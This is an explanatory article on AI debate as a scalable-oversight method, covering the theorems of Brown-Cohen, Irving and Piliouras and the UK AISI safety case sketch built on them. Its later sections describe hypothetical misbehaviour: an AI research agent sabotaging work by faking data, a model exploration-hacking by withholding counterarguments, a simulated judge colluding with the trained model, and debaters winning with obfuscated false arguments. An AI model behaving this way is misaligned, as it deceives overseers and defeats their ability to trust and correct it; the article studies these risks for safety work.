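# Georgios Piliouras's debate theory and the safety-case agenda of Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute

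## The debate proposal, its authors and the two institutions

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems in which two systems argue over an answer and a weaker judge, human or simulated, decides which one wins. Since 2023 Georgios Piliouras, a game theorist at Google DeepMind, has worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and others on three papers that prove when such a judge can reach correct answers. Irving spent most of that period at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government. AISI has sketched an argument for the safety of future AI systems, and the argument would use theorems of this kind.

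Engineers call such an argument a safety case. AISI defines it as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in one stated setting, whether during training or in use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. The definition common in safety engineering, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), also requires a body of evidence that supports the argument and makes it "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A theorem can supply some of the argument's structure, but evidence is needed to show whether real models and real judges meet the theorem's assumptions.

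### The 2018 proposal

Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, which means giving accurate training feedback to AI systems on tasks too hard or too long for people to judge directly. Developers already train language models on human judgments of their output, and this works as long as people can tell good output from bad. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that a second AI system should help the judge by arguing against what the first one says.

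Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) illustrate the idea in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a code change too long for anyone to review in full. One model writes the change, and a second claims that a particular function in it returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first model traces through the function and argues that the value is right. The second disputes one step of that trace, a library call, saying that the library behaves differently. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge then only has to check the version number, and can reward the right debater without understanding the rest of the code. The verdict is evidence about the whole change only because the second model had every incentive to challenge the weakest point in it.

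In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Developers would train the debaters by having a model play against itself, as DeepMind did with its Go programs.

Irving and colleagues pictured the full case for an answer as a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, which may be far too large to show to a person. A single debate follows one path down the tree. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between two professionals helps an amateur see which of them is better. This works only if one exposed flaw is enough to defeat an argument, however many other points the debater has made.

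The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question for each setting and listed several ways it could fail. Judges might side with whatever they already believed, or fail to follow a long exchange. A much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one could not refute. Training might also cycle, with both models learning to be honest and then, without practice, forgetting how to expose lies, so that one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

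The one experiment in the 2018 paper used images instead of language. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued for different labels by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, an image classifier that received only those pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels, and debate raised this to 88.9%. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them, which makes the task much easier for a judge than an argument in words.

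### Judges, oracles and unlimited computation

The theory of debate borrows from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can settle the problems in the class called P. If one AI system may propose a solution x for H to check, the reach grows to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. A second system that may answer with an objection y takes it one level further. The answer to a question q is then "yes" exactly when

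∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when the first debater has some move x that survives every reply y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of the formula. If the number of rounds may itself grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is in PSPACE. So is simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, as long as a description of its state stays small.

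An example in the 2018 paper shows both the power of this result and its weakness. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers have up to 200 binary digits. Bob disputes the total, so Alice also gives the count for the lower half of the range, which determines the count she must defend for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false too, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 200 rounds, they disagree over a single number. The judge has done nothing harder than addition until this point, and now tests whether that number is prime.

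But an honest Alice has to know the true count before she starts. For numbers of n binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues could cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which here is 2^100, or about 10^30. The theorem covers this case because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. No real model has that, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a real model could carry out the honest strategy, or whether a liar would have the advantage once both sides have limits. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only".

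Piliouras's first paper on the subject, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), addresses this gap by requiring that the honest debater be able to win with a polynomial amount of computation. It also represents people with a human-judgement oracle instead of a known program H. The oracle answers single questions, but nobody can inspect its workings. During training, a question from the judge to the oracle represents asking a human rater, which is the expensive part. A question from a debater represents the model's own prediction of what a person would say, which takes no human time. The oracle can also represent other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings.

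A classic theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem. The theorem requires a precisely defined mathematical task, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it becomes false when the computation depends on black-box answers. Competition between two debaters avoids this limitation, which is a reason to prefer debate to a single model explaining itself.

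In this model, a debate protocol succeeds if it is complete, meaning that a debater defending a true claim can win, and sound, meaning that a debater defending a false claim can be beaten. The 2023 definition expresses both properties as probabilities because human judgement is noisy. If the claim is true, its honest defender must persuade the judge with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does. If it is false, an honest opponent must keep that probability to at most s. The definition requires c > 1/2 > s, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s.

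The theory takes the oracle's answers as given, so the "true" answer here is the one that very extensive human checking would support. If people get some kind of question systematically wrong, the oracle's answers will be wrong too, and a debater could exploit this. In conference slides for the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left biased human judgement to future work, along with the problem that a debater may lie without knowing where the flaw in its own argument is.

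### Obfuscated arguments

That second problem predates the joint papers. Barnes and Christiano described it in *Debate update* in 2020, after a project in which people debated under structured rules. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate, even if both know it exists.

It arises in recursive debate, where a debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one, and the debater splits that one in turn. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach its answer by a fairly short computation, while the version people could check step by step is too long for the system to write out. Recursion helps because the debaters visit only a small part of the long version.

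In the standard example, N is the product of two very large primes, but Alice claims that N is itself prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and N into, say, ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor of N. Bob knows that she is wrong because the Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that N is composite. However, the test does not reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a feasible time for numbers of this size; the security of the RSA cryptosystem depends on that. Bob therefore has to guess which interval contains a factor. Alice divides that interval into ten smaller ones, and he guesses again. At some point he will almost certainly pick an interval that contains no factor. From then on, everything Alice says is true, the judge confirms it, and she wins the debate with a false claim.

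A judge who could run the Miller-Rabin test would not need this debate, but the example represents questions where only the debaters have such indirect evidence. Letting Bob win by declaring that there must be a mistake somewhere would not help, because he could say the same of a sound argument and the judge could not tell the two cases apart.

This is especially awkward for the theory because Alice needs no special ability and cannot factor N either. Her strategy takes little computation while Bob's only sure reply is intractable, which reverses the central claim of 2018. The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by dropping recursion and having the debaters write out the whole human-checkable argument. The 2025 protocol brings recursion back and limits the damage by having Bob assign probabilities to Alice's subclaims.

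### The people and the papers

Piliouras came to debate from game theory. He took his doctorate at Cornell in 2010 under Éva Tardos, and his work combines game theory, learning theory, dynamical systems and algorithms, according to *Georgios Piliouras*, his profile at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). Much of it concerns how programs behave as they adapt to one another, and whether they ever reach a stable state. Piliouras lists among his recent papers an impossibility result on convergence to Nash equilibrium, the state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. That result is about games in general, whereas debate is a two-player zero-sum game, a class whose equilibria are much easier to compute. Still, the 2018 authors knew of no theory to explain why self-play should converge to optimal play in debate, and that question is close to his field.

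Brown-Cohen has been at DeepMind throughout. He also co-wrote a follow-up, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), without Piliouras or Irving.

Irving has worked at both institutions. He led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, where he still worked when the first joint paper came out. He took a post as research director at AISI (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) in December 2023 and started in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, an early account of the job, he said he spent most of his time on safety cases for loss of control, which are arguments that people will keep control of an AI system. He later became chief scientist. In May 2026 he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to start a nonprofit for alignment research. He plans to pursue a portfolio of approaches there, and said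 that no single bet in the field is all that likely to work.

The three joint papers are:

- **November 2023:** *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, all then at DeepMind. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of it in 2024.
- **June 2025:** *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by the same three. The corrected version of July 2026 adds Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who found and repaired an error in the main theorem.
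- **February 2026:** Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, on how little of a debate the judge has to read. The other authors are Simon Marshall of AISI, Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa, Piliouras, and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers University.

The names on each paper are in alphabetical order, except for the three authors who joined for the correction, so the order does not show who contributed what.

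Piliouras has said little in public about debate outside these papers. He gave a talk called "Scalable AI Safety via Efficient Debate Games" at a Berkeley workshop on 14 April 2025 (IVADO, *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*). The organisers mention the talk in part of one sentence of their report, IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025), and in their own interpretation group it with work on how interacting AI systems can fail in unexpected ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such failures, lists him among more than forty authors. On his homepage, he records an invitation to AISI's alignment conference in October 2025, names AI safety as one of his research interests and says that he wants to understand both the capabilities and the risks of systems made up of many adapting agents.

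## What the debate theorems guarantee and what they assume

The four protocols published since 2023 differ mainly in how much of an argument the debaters have to write down and in who has to find the flaw if the argument is false.

### Writing out the whole argument

In the simplest protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Alice writes out every step of her argument. Bob then names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks it against the earlier steps it relies on. For an argument of T steps, each debater needs time proportional to T log T, roughly what it takes to carry out the argument once. The judge queries the human-judgement oracle a fixed number of times, however large T is.

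Within that time limit, an honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob finds it by carrying out the argument himself and comparing his steps with hers. Alice cannot obfuscate, because she has to write out every step. The protocol also works when Alice has to find the solution as well as argue for it, because she gives Bob the solution and he doesn't need to be able to find it himself.

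The theorem assumes that there is a full argument people could check step by step and that Alice writes all of it. For the code change described earlier, she would have to supply documentation that answers any plausible objection in advance. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, a very capable system may also do computations that have no version short enough for people to check, and the theorem does not cover those.

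People also disagree with one another, so the main protocol in the paper treats each human answer as random. At every step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. The debaters jointly produce a random number, which neither can control, and use it to turn her probability into an answer. Bob can stop the debate at any step and object. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out, saying there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters judge that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

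Small errors can add up over a long argument, so this version needs a further condition. Let M be the procedure that Alice follows, O the true oracle and O′ any other. M is K-Lipschitz if, on every question x,

|P[M with O answers yes] − P[M with O′ answers yes]| < K · max |P[O says yes] − P[O′ says yes]|,

where the maximum runs over all the single questions one could put to the oracle. With a small K, slightly wrong estimates of human judgement cannot change the conclusion much. An honest debater then wins with probability at least 3/5, and the number of human judgements grows with K² but not with T.

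That number is large, though. The protocol sets d = 150K, and after an objection the judge collects 192d² · ln 100 human judgements, or about 19.9 million for a single disputed step when K = 1. The constant in the proof is not optimised, and Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, would reduce the total to about 3.3 million. Most of that remainder comes from the narrow tolerance, since Alice's stated probability has to be within 1/600 of the raters' share. With the published constant, debate saves human effort only if the procedure would otherwise need more than about 20 million judgements. The theorem describes how human effort scales with the length of the task and should not be read as an estimate of the effort needed in practice.

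The result for noisy judgement also has a computer-checked proof in the language Lean. According to the notes for DeepMind's code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the proof covers the protocol's correctness and the number of questions to the oracle, but not other running time or memory.

### Estimating where the flaw lies

Prover-estimator debate (2025) goes back to splitting claims but gives Bob a different job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims as before. Bob, the estimator, no longer chooses which one to attack. He only says how likely each is to be true, and Alice chooses where the debate continues. A round works like this:

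1. Bob has already given a probability p that the current claim is true. Alice says whether p is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. A trusted random draw turns these probabilities into yes-or-no answers, and an agreed rule combines the answers into a result for the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
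4. If Alice said that p was too low, she receives the result minus p. If she said it was too high, she receives p minus the result. Bob loses whatever she gains.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the next round starts from Bob's probability for it. In the last round the human-judgement oracle supplies the result.

Apart from a small payment at the start for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, Alice can earn only by predicting the direction of his errors.

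Letting Bob answer with probabilities defeats obfuscation. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. In the older recursive debate, Bob had to find the false one. Now he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while saying that they cannot all be true, which fits his low estimate for the main claim. To win, Alice has to find a subclaim on which he is badly wrong. She will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is only ten percentage points off. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point, which leaves her almost nothing to win.

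The general proof shows that there are always probabilities Bob could give that Alice cannot tell from the truth, on average over the questions. It constructs them by starting from uniform guesses and correcting them whenever Alice could detect a difference, and it bounds the number of corrections. But every correction requires the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob has a strategy that takes fairly little computation, but a real Bob would have to learn it in training.

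Bob's new freedom makes life harder for an honest Alice. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the main claim needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates as before: 90% for each subclaim, and no chance that all ten are true. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but only ten points off on any subclaim that Alice could pick. To rule out such cases, the theorem requires her argument to be stable. Let P give the subclaims y₁, …, y_q their correct answers, and let P′ be any other set of joint probabilities for them. The argument is ρ-stable if

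|P′(main claim) − P(main claim)| ≤ ρ · max |P′(yᵢ) − P(yᵢ)|,

where the maximum is over the q subclaims. When the main claim needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that what Alice earns when she finally catches Bob outweighs her losses up to then.

The error that Chen, Li and Xun found in the first preprint's main theorem came from defining stability with conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to the ones before it. The corrected definition, given above, uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true taken alone. Bob's dishonest estimate shows the difference. Each of his marginal probabilities is off by ten points, but he puts the chance of the tenth subclaim at zero given that the first nine are true, when it should be 100%. A condition that limited only the effect of small conditional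 errors would not restrain him.

The corrected theorem has two halves:

- **Completeness:** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable way to split her claim, she can secure a minimum expected payoff against any Bob, however powerful.
- **Soundness:** Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who limits her average payoff, and the limit falls as she gives more wrong answers.

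Only completeness depends on stability. A truthful Alice may lose because her argument is unstable, but a liar gains nothing from instability.

The extra computing power Bob needs depends on the number of subclaims, q. To keep Alice's gain in a round below δ, he needs a circuit whose size grows as q · 2^(3q)/δ², because it has to represent a probability for every combination of answers. The factor q · 2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims and about 1.2 billion for nine, so the theorem treats q as a constant. But the most stable arguments tend to rest on many separate pieces of evidence, which means more subclaims and a much larger circuit.

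The guarantee is also weaker than the 2023 one in two respects. It holds on average over a set of questions, so the judge may still get a particular question wrong. It also applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob finds the best response to it, so Bob cannot learn one honest strategy that works against every opponent. The guarantee does not cover whether training reaches such an equilibrium.

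How widely the theorem applies depends on how many real arguments are stable. Mathematical proofs usually are not, because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might submit machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep debate for conclusions that rest on noisy evidence. Beth Barnes, who helped describe the obfuscation problem in 2020, commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up claims.

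### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses another measure of the judge's work, the number of bits that the judge has to read. For a circuit, which is a network of s simple logic gates, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂(s) bits, and three more bits for Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of 2³⁰ gates, about a billion, the judge reads 33 bits. Little improvement is possible, because the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits for any function that depends on all n bits of its input.

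The debaters in this model have unlimited computing power. They do not need it to evaluate a billion gates, but the paper's wider result requires it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if an efficient debate can settle a problem, some debate can settle it with a judge who reads only on the order of log n bits. With unlimited power, Bob can always find the flaw, so obfuscation does not arise. The result therefore does not help with obfuscation when computing power is limited, which is the problem prover-estimator debate was designed for.

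### Checking the structure and sampling

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives Bob a simpler task. Alice splits her claim and states her own answer to each subclaim. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there. After d splits, the judge asks the oracle a single question.

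Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. Call a set B of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight:

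ρ = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the subclaims in each sensitive block.

The quantity ρ is equivalent to the stability measure in prover-estimator debate, which is why both are written with the same letter. Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, where tᵢ is the subclaim's weight and ρ is the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong form a sensitive block, because correcting them would correct the conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1, so Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he exposes her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Bob needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which subclaims are false.

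Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says 66 do, at least 17 of those must be wrong for the claim to be false. A paper picked at random from the 66 then has about a one in four chance of being wrong, and ρ is about 4. If she says only 50 do, one wrong paper is enough to overturn the majority, and ρ is 50.

If each of the 99 subclaims rests on 99 more, and each of those on another 99, the full tree has 99³ leaves, about 970,000. If two thirds of the subclaims support the claim at every level, the number of debates needed scales as 4³ = 64. About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, then give a 95% chance of catching a false claim. If only 50 of 99 support it at every level, the number scales as 50³ = 125,000, and the same chance requires about 375,000 debates. The 2023 protocol could settle the claim in either case with one human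 judgement, but Alice would have to write out the whole tree first.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for every individual question. Honesty is also a dominant strategy. An honest Alice always wins if she has a tree of low enough sensitivity and can answer the subclaims in it, and an honest Bob follows the same procedure against every opponent. Bob can immediately reject the obfuscated primality argument without knowing anything about factors. The argument fails if any one of the ten intervals contains a factor, so its sensitivity is 10, which is above the limit of 4. However, he would also reject it if the number were prime.

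Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better as long as human judgement is a black box. In their proof, Bob and the judge act as one checker who can see the entire tree, which has a different question at every leaf. If each split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, some set of leaves could reverse the conclusion while the checker is unlikely to look at any of them. To be right 90% of the time, the checker needs at least 0.8 · ρ^d answers from the oracle, or 100,000 in the example with 50 of 99. This count includes Bob's own predictions of what people would say, so moving work from the judge to Bob does not avoid the bound. A better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgement works internally. The classical way of doing this amounts to reading the judge's code, which Li and colleagues think is implausible with people.

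### Doing without the second debater

All four protocols rely on a second debater who plays well. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that this may be unrealistic, because debate needs two models with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of them truthful. The objection about equal abilities applies more to debate in practice than to the theorems. The 2023 protocol and the one by Li and colleagues protect an honest debater even from an opponent with unlimited computing power, and prover-estimator debate needs Bob to be somewhat stronger than Alice. But the theorems prove only that an honest strategy would succeed. If the model playing Bob cannot play that strategy, or has no incentive to, the judge has no protection.

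Debate theorists wanted a second debater because the classic single-prover theorem does not relativise, meaning that it need not hold when everyone involved can consult the same black box. As Chen and colleagues report, AISI's alignment team considers relativising essential: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". Suppose a conclusion depends on thousands of unpredictable answers from the black box and changes if any one of them does. A lone prover could falsify one answer, and the verifier would have to check them all to find it. In a debate, Bob, the second debater, can point to it. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover system can handle every computation of this kind.

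Chen and colleagues get around this by considering only ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In their most efficient protocol for this case, the prover first commits to a complete list of questions and answers, using a cryptographic hash that makes later changes detectable. The prover then gives a short proof that this list leads to the claimed result. The verifier checks 2/ε randomly chosen entries against the oracle. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance of missing them all is at most 1/e², about 14%. With ε at 1%, this takes 200 human judgements. The protocol is secure only against provers who cannot break the cryptography, but the paper also gives a slower version that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power.

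Robustness is close to the stability that debate needs. In the tree with two-thirds support at every level, reversing the top answer takes at least 17³ = 4,913 wrong leaves, or 0.5% of the total. Checking a single prover would therefore take about 400 spot checks, a few times as many as debate needs for the same confidence. The prover's work differs more, because a single prover has to compute and commit to all 970,000 answers, while Alice builds only the branches Bob selects.

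Another protocol from Chen and colleagues needs only one oracle question and no robustness, provided that a low-degree polynomial can describe the oracle. Any database can be encoded this way, so the protocol suits checking claims against a body of text better than it suits human judgement. In both settings, the verifier must have an exact description of the computation from the start. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when there is no such description, as when developers train a model on a task that nobody knows how to do.

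## How the theorems enter the safety case, and what they leave open

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, May 2025) describes how a developer might one day use a debate theorem to argue that an AI system is safe. All four authors, including Irving, worked at AISI at the time. The sketch was the first AI safety case sketch to rest mainly on theory about training instead of test results. Many of its details are hypothetical and depend on future research.

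The sketch concerns an AI company that uses a language-model agent for its own AI research. The agent is slightly better than people at this work and runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a research question, and the agent may use the data centre in any way for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, during which it does work that would take people one to two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. A second copy of the model advises developers directly but cannot run code, and it would need a similar safety case.

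The danger that Buhl and colleagues examine in detail is sabotage: the agent might fake data or slip false claims into a paper. The developer would train the model through debate to give correct answers, and would then have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
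3. Further training during deployment keeps that share below a somewhat larger limit, ε.
4. In this setting, a system with an error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable harm.

### What a proof can supply

Buhl and colleagues break each claim into subclaims until they reach boxes of evidence, some of which they leave empty. Two of the boxes need a proof about the debate protocol. For claim 1, the developer must show that models with realistic computing power could play at equilibrium, with Bob needing only polynomially more computation than Alice. The proof for claim 2 compares debate with M, an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and shows every branch to a judge. Nobody could run M in practice, but a good protocol would give almost the same answers.

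The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate for both boxes before its proof was public, and the first published version contained an error that Chen, Li and Xun later repaired. The correction's effect on the sketch has to be inferred. Both boxes now need the corrected theorem. The correction also changes what a developer must show about the questions themselves. An argument now has to withstand more kinds of error to count as stable, so fewer arguments will qualify. Claims 3 and 4 change only through the value of ε′ that they take from claim 2.

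The corrected theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also requires training to come very close to equilibrium, so the word "approximate" in claim 1 allows little slack. For a developer to conclude that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly, the theorem requires that neither debater could gain more than about 0.01/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy, where d is the number of levels of splitting and the largest payoff in the last round is 1. With d = 3, this limit is 1/25,600 for ρ = 4 and one millionth for ρ = 10. The share of questions for which Alice has no stable argument, or cannot answer all the subclaims, must be equally small.

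The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues would probably fill the same two boxes with a stronger result, though this too is inference. Bob can compute his own strategy efficiently, whereas Buhl and colleagues were unsure whether the debaters for prover-estimator debate could be constructed efficiently. The guarantee also holds for every question, which matters because a capable model might choose to be wrong on the questions where errors do the most harm. Li and colleagues say that training towards a dominant strategy is in practice much more stable than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium, which would help with claim 1 if it holds for debate. The new protocol still needs stable arguments and reliable human judgement.

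### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

An equilibrium may exist without training finding it. Buhl and colleagues cite, as weak evidence that training could find it, that computers can quickly solve Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but they acknowledge that debate is not such a game. They also have no strong evidence against the possibility that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps, might stop at a solution that is only locally good. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a training method that converges. They advise developers to update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he is always close to his best response when she learns.

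Piliouras's earlier work gives a reason for caution. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied zero-sum games in which every player uses a rule from a common family called "follow the regularised leader". Each player moves towards whatever would have worked best so far, while a penalty term discourages betting everything on one option. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium both choose at random, but these learners never settle there. When one leans towards heads, the other adjusts, which pushes the first towards tails, and so on. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that in games of this kind, play returns arbitrarily close to almost any starting point, infinitely often. In zero-sum games generally, play can converge only if there is a unique equilibrium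 and neither player randomises in it.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier papers that model debate as a repeated game and show that the average of play over time converges to equilibrium. But a developer normally deploys the model from the end of training, not an average of all its earlier versions.

Neither Buhl and colleagues nor Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss the cycling result, so applying it to debate is an inference, and it may not fully carry over. The theorem describes idealised players who adjust continuously and simultaneously, whereas the recommended training lets Bob catch up before Alice moves again. Developers may also be able to prevent cycling. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) extends the result to games with hidden information and shows that several ways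 of changing the rewards restore convergence, though to a slightly different equilibrium.

Lechner and colleagues raise another difficulty. Earlier theory assumes that the debaters know the judge's rule, but in training they have to learn it from one verdict at a time. The researchers construct problems that two opposed debaters can never learn to answer, although two cooperating debaters would learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Real tasks may be easier, because a language model starts with a good deal of information about how people judge.

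Buhl and colleagues guess that the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain behaviour so that training never reinforces it. For example, a model might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Its reward would then level off as it would at a real equilibrium, and no theorem about equilibria helps a developer tell the two cases apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average payoff to judge whether training has succeeded, but this works only if Bob plays close to his best. If he holds back, her average payoff may be just as high when her answers are wrong.

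The sketch therefore requires evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards, which Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. They do not know how to get one. They suggest training another model to predict the gains from further exploration, or sampling many answers from a trusted model to see what rewards are achievable. A developer could also keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward hardly falls, that would be some evidence against exploration hacking. This test is weaker when one model plays both roles, because a model that withholds arguments as Alice may also withhold them as Bob. Buhl and colleagues expect a solution to need new methods for looking inside models. They still prefer this problem to detecting scheming in general, because "not passing up reward" is much easier to define.

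### Whether the answers are true

Even at a perfect equilibrium, debate is only as reliable as M, the exhaustive procedure it imitates. Some knowledge is hard to put into arguments. An experienced researcher may sense which experiment is promising without being able to defend the choice step by step, and this limits the questions debate can settle. False arguments that look sound are more dangerous. A debater could use the same term in different senses in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim would not notice. Cross-examination, which questions a copy of the debater that has no memory of the debate, can expose this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

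Human judgement is a larger problem, because the theorems take it as given. In the sketch, a model simulates the human judge, so the developer must show that people make few systematic errors and that the model simulates them accurately. Trial debates on problems with known answers would help measure people's errors, but people may do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check. The simulating model might also misrepresent people on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the model in training. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

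They also say that random errors should average out during training, which leaves the question of how many systematic errors a developer can accept. Lechner and colleagues show that a judge's errors can do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning. In online learning, where the learner normally sees the correct label after each guess, k wrong labels add only slightly more than k mistakes in the long run. For debate, they construct problems on which k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d·k, where d is the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge. If the judge is wrong in 1% of debates, the model could stay wrong on a much larger share of questions however long it trains. The proof allows the errors to fall in the worst possible places, so it does not contradict the point about random errors.

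The Alignment Team at UK AISI has proposed weakening the assumption about people. Designers would assume that people are wrong on some unknown small share of questions. The protocol would then check whether errors on such a share could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they could.

Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence box for stability empty. Instability makes prover-estimator debate less useful, possibly much less, but not unsafe. The Alignment Team expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable step. For instance, a debater may restate the problem and then offer many separate pieces of evidence. If the restatement is wrong, the whole argument fails, even when the evidence is robust.

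### How many errors the setting can tolerate

For claim 3, the developer keeps using debate after release. The debaters argue over every answer and action, and the developer retrains the model every k steps. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total harm over T decisions might then grow no faster than

D·k·√T + D·ε′·T,

where D is the most that any single decision can cost. (They write ρ for this cost, but it has nothing to do with stability.) More frequent retraining shrinks the first term. It does nothing to the second, which keeps growing in proportion to T, so the safety case needs a setting in which D is small. This is what makes it a low-stakes setting.

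The argument for claim 4 assumes the worst about every remaining error. Suppose effective sabotage takes at least Z bad actions. If a run consists of 1,000 actions and the error rate ε is 1%, the agent will take about ten bad actions on average, so Z must be well above ten. As a further check, a separately trained version of the model debates the finished paper n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repetition adds little protection against an error that exploits a common human bias, because the same error could get through all n debates.

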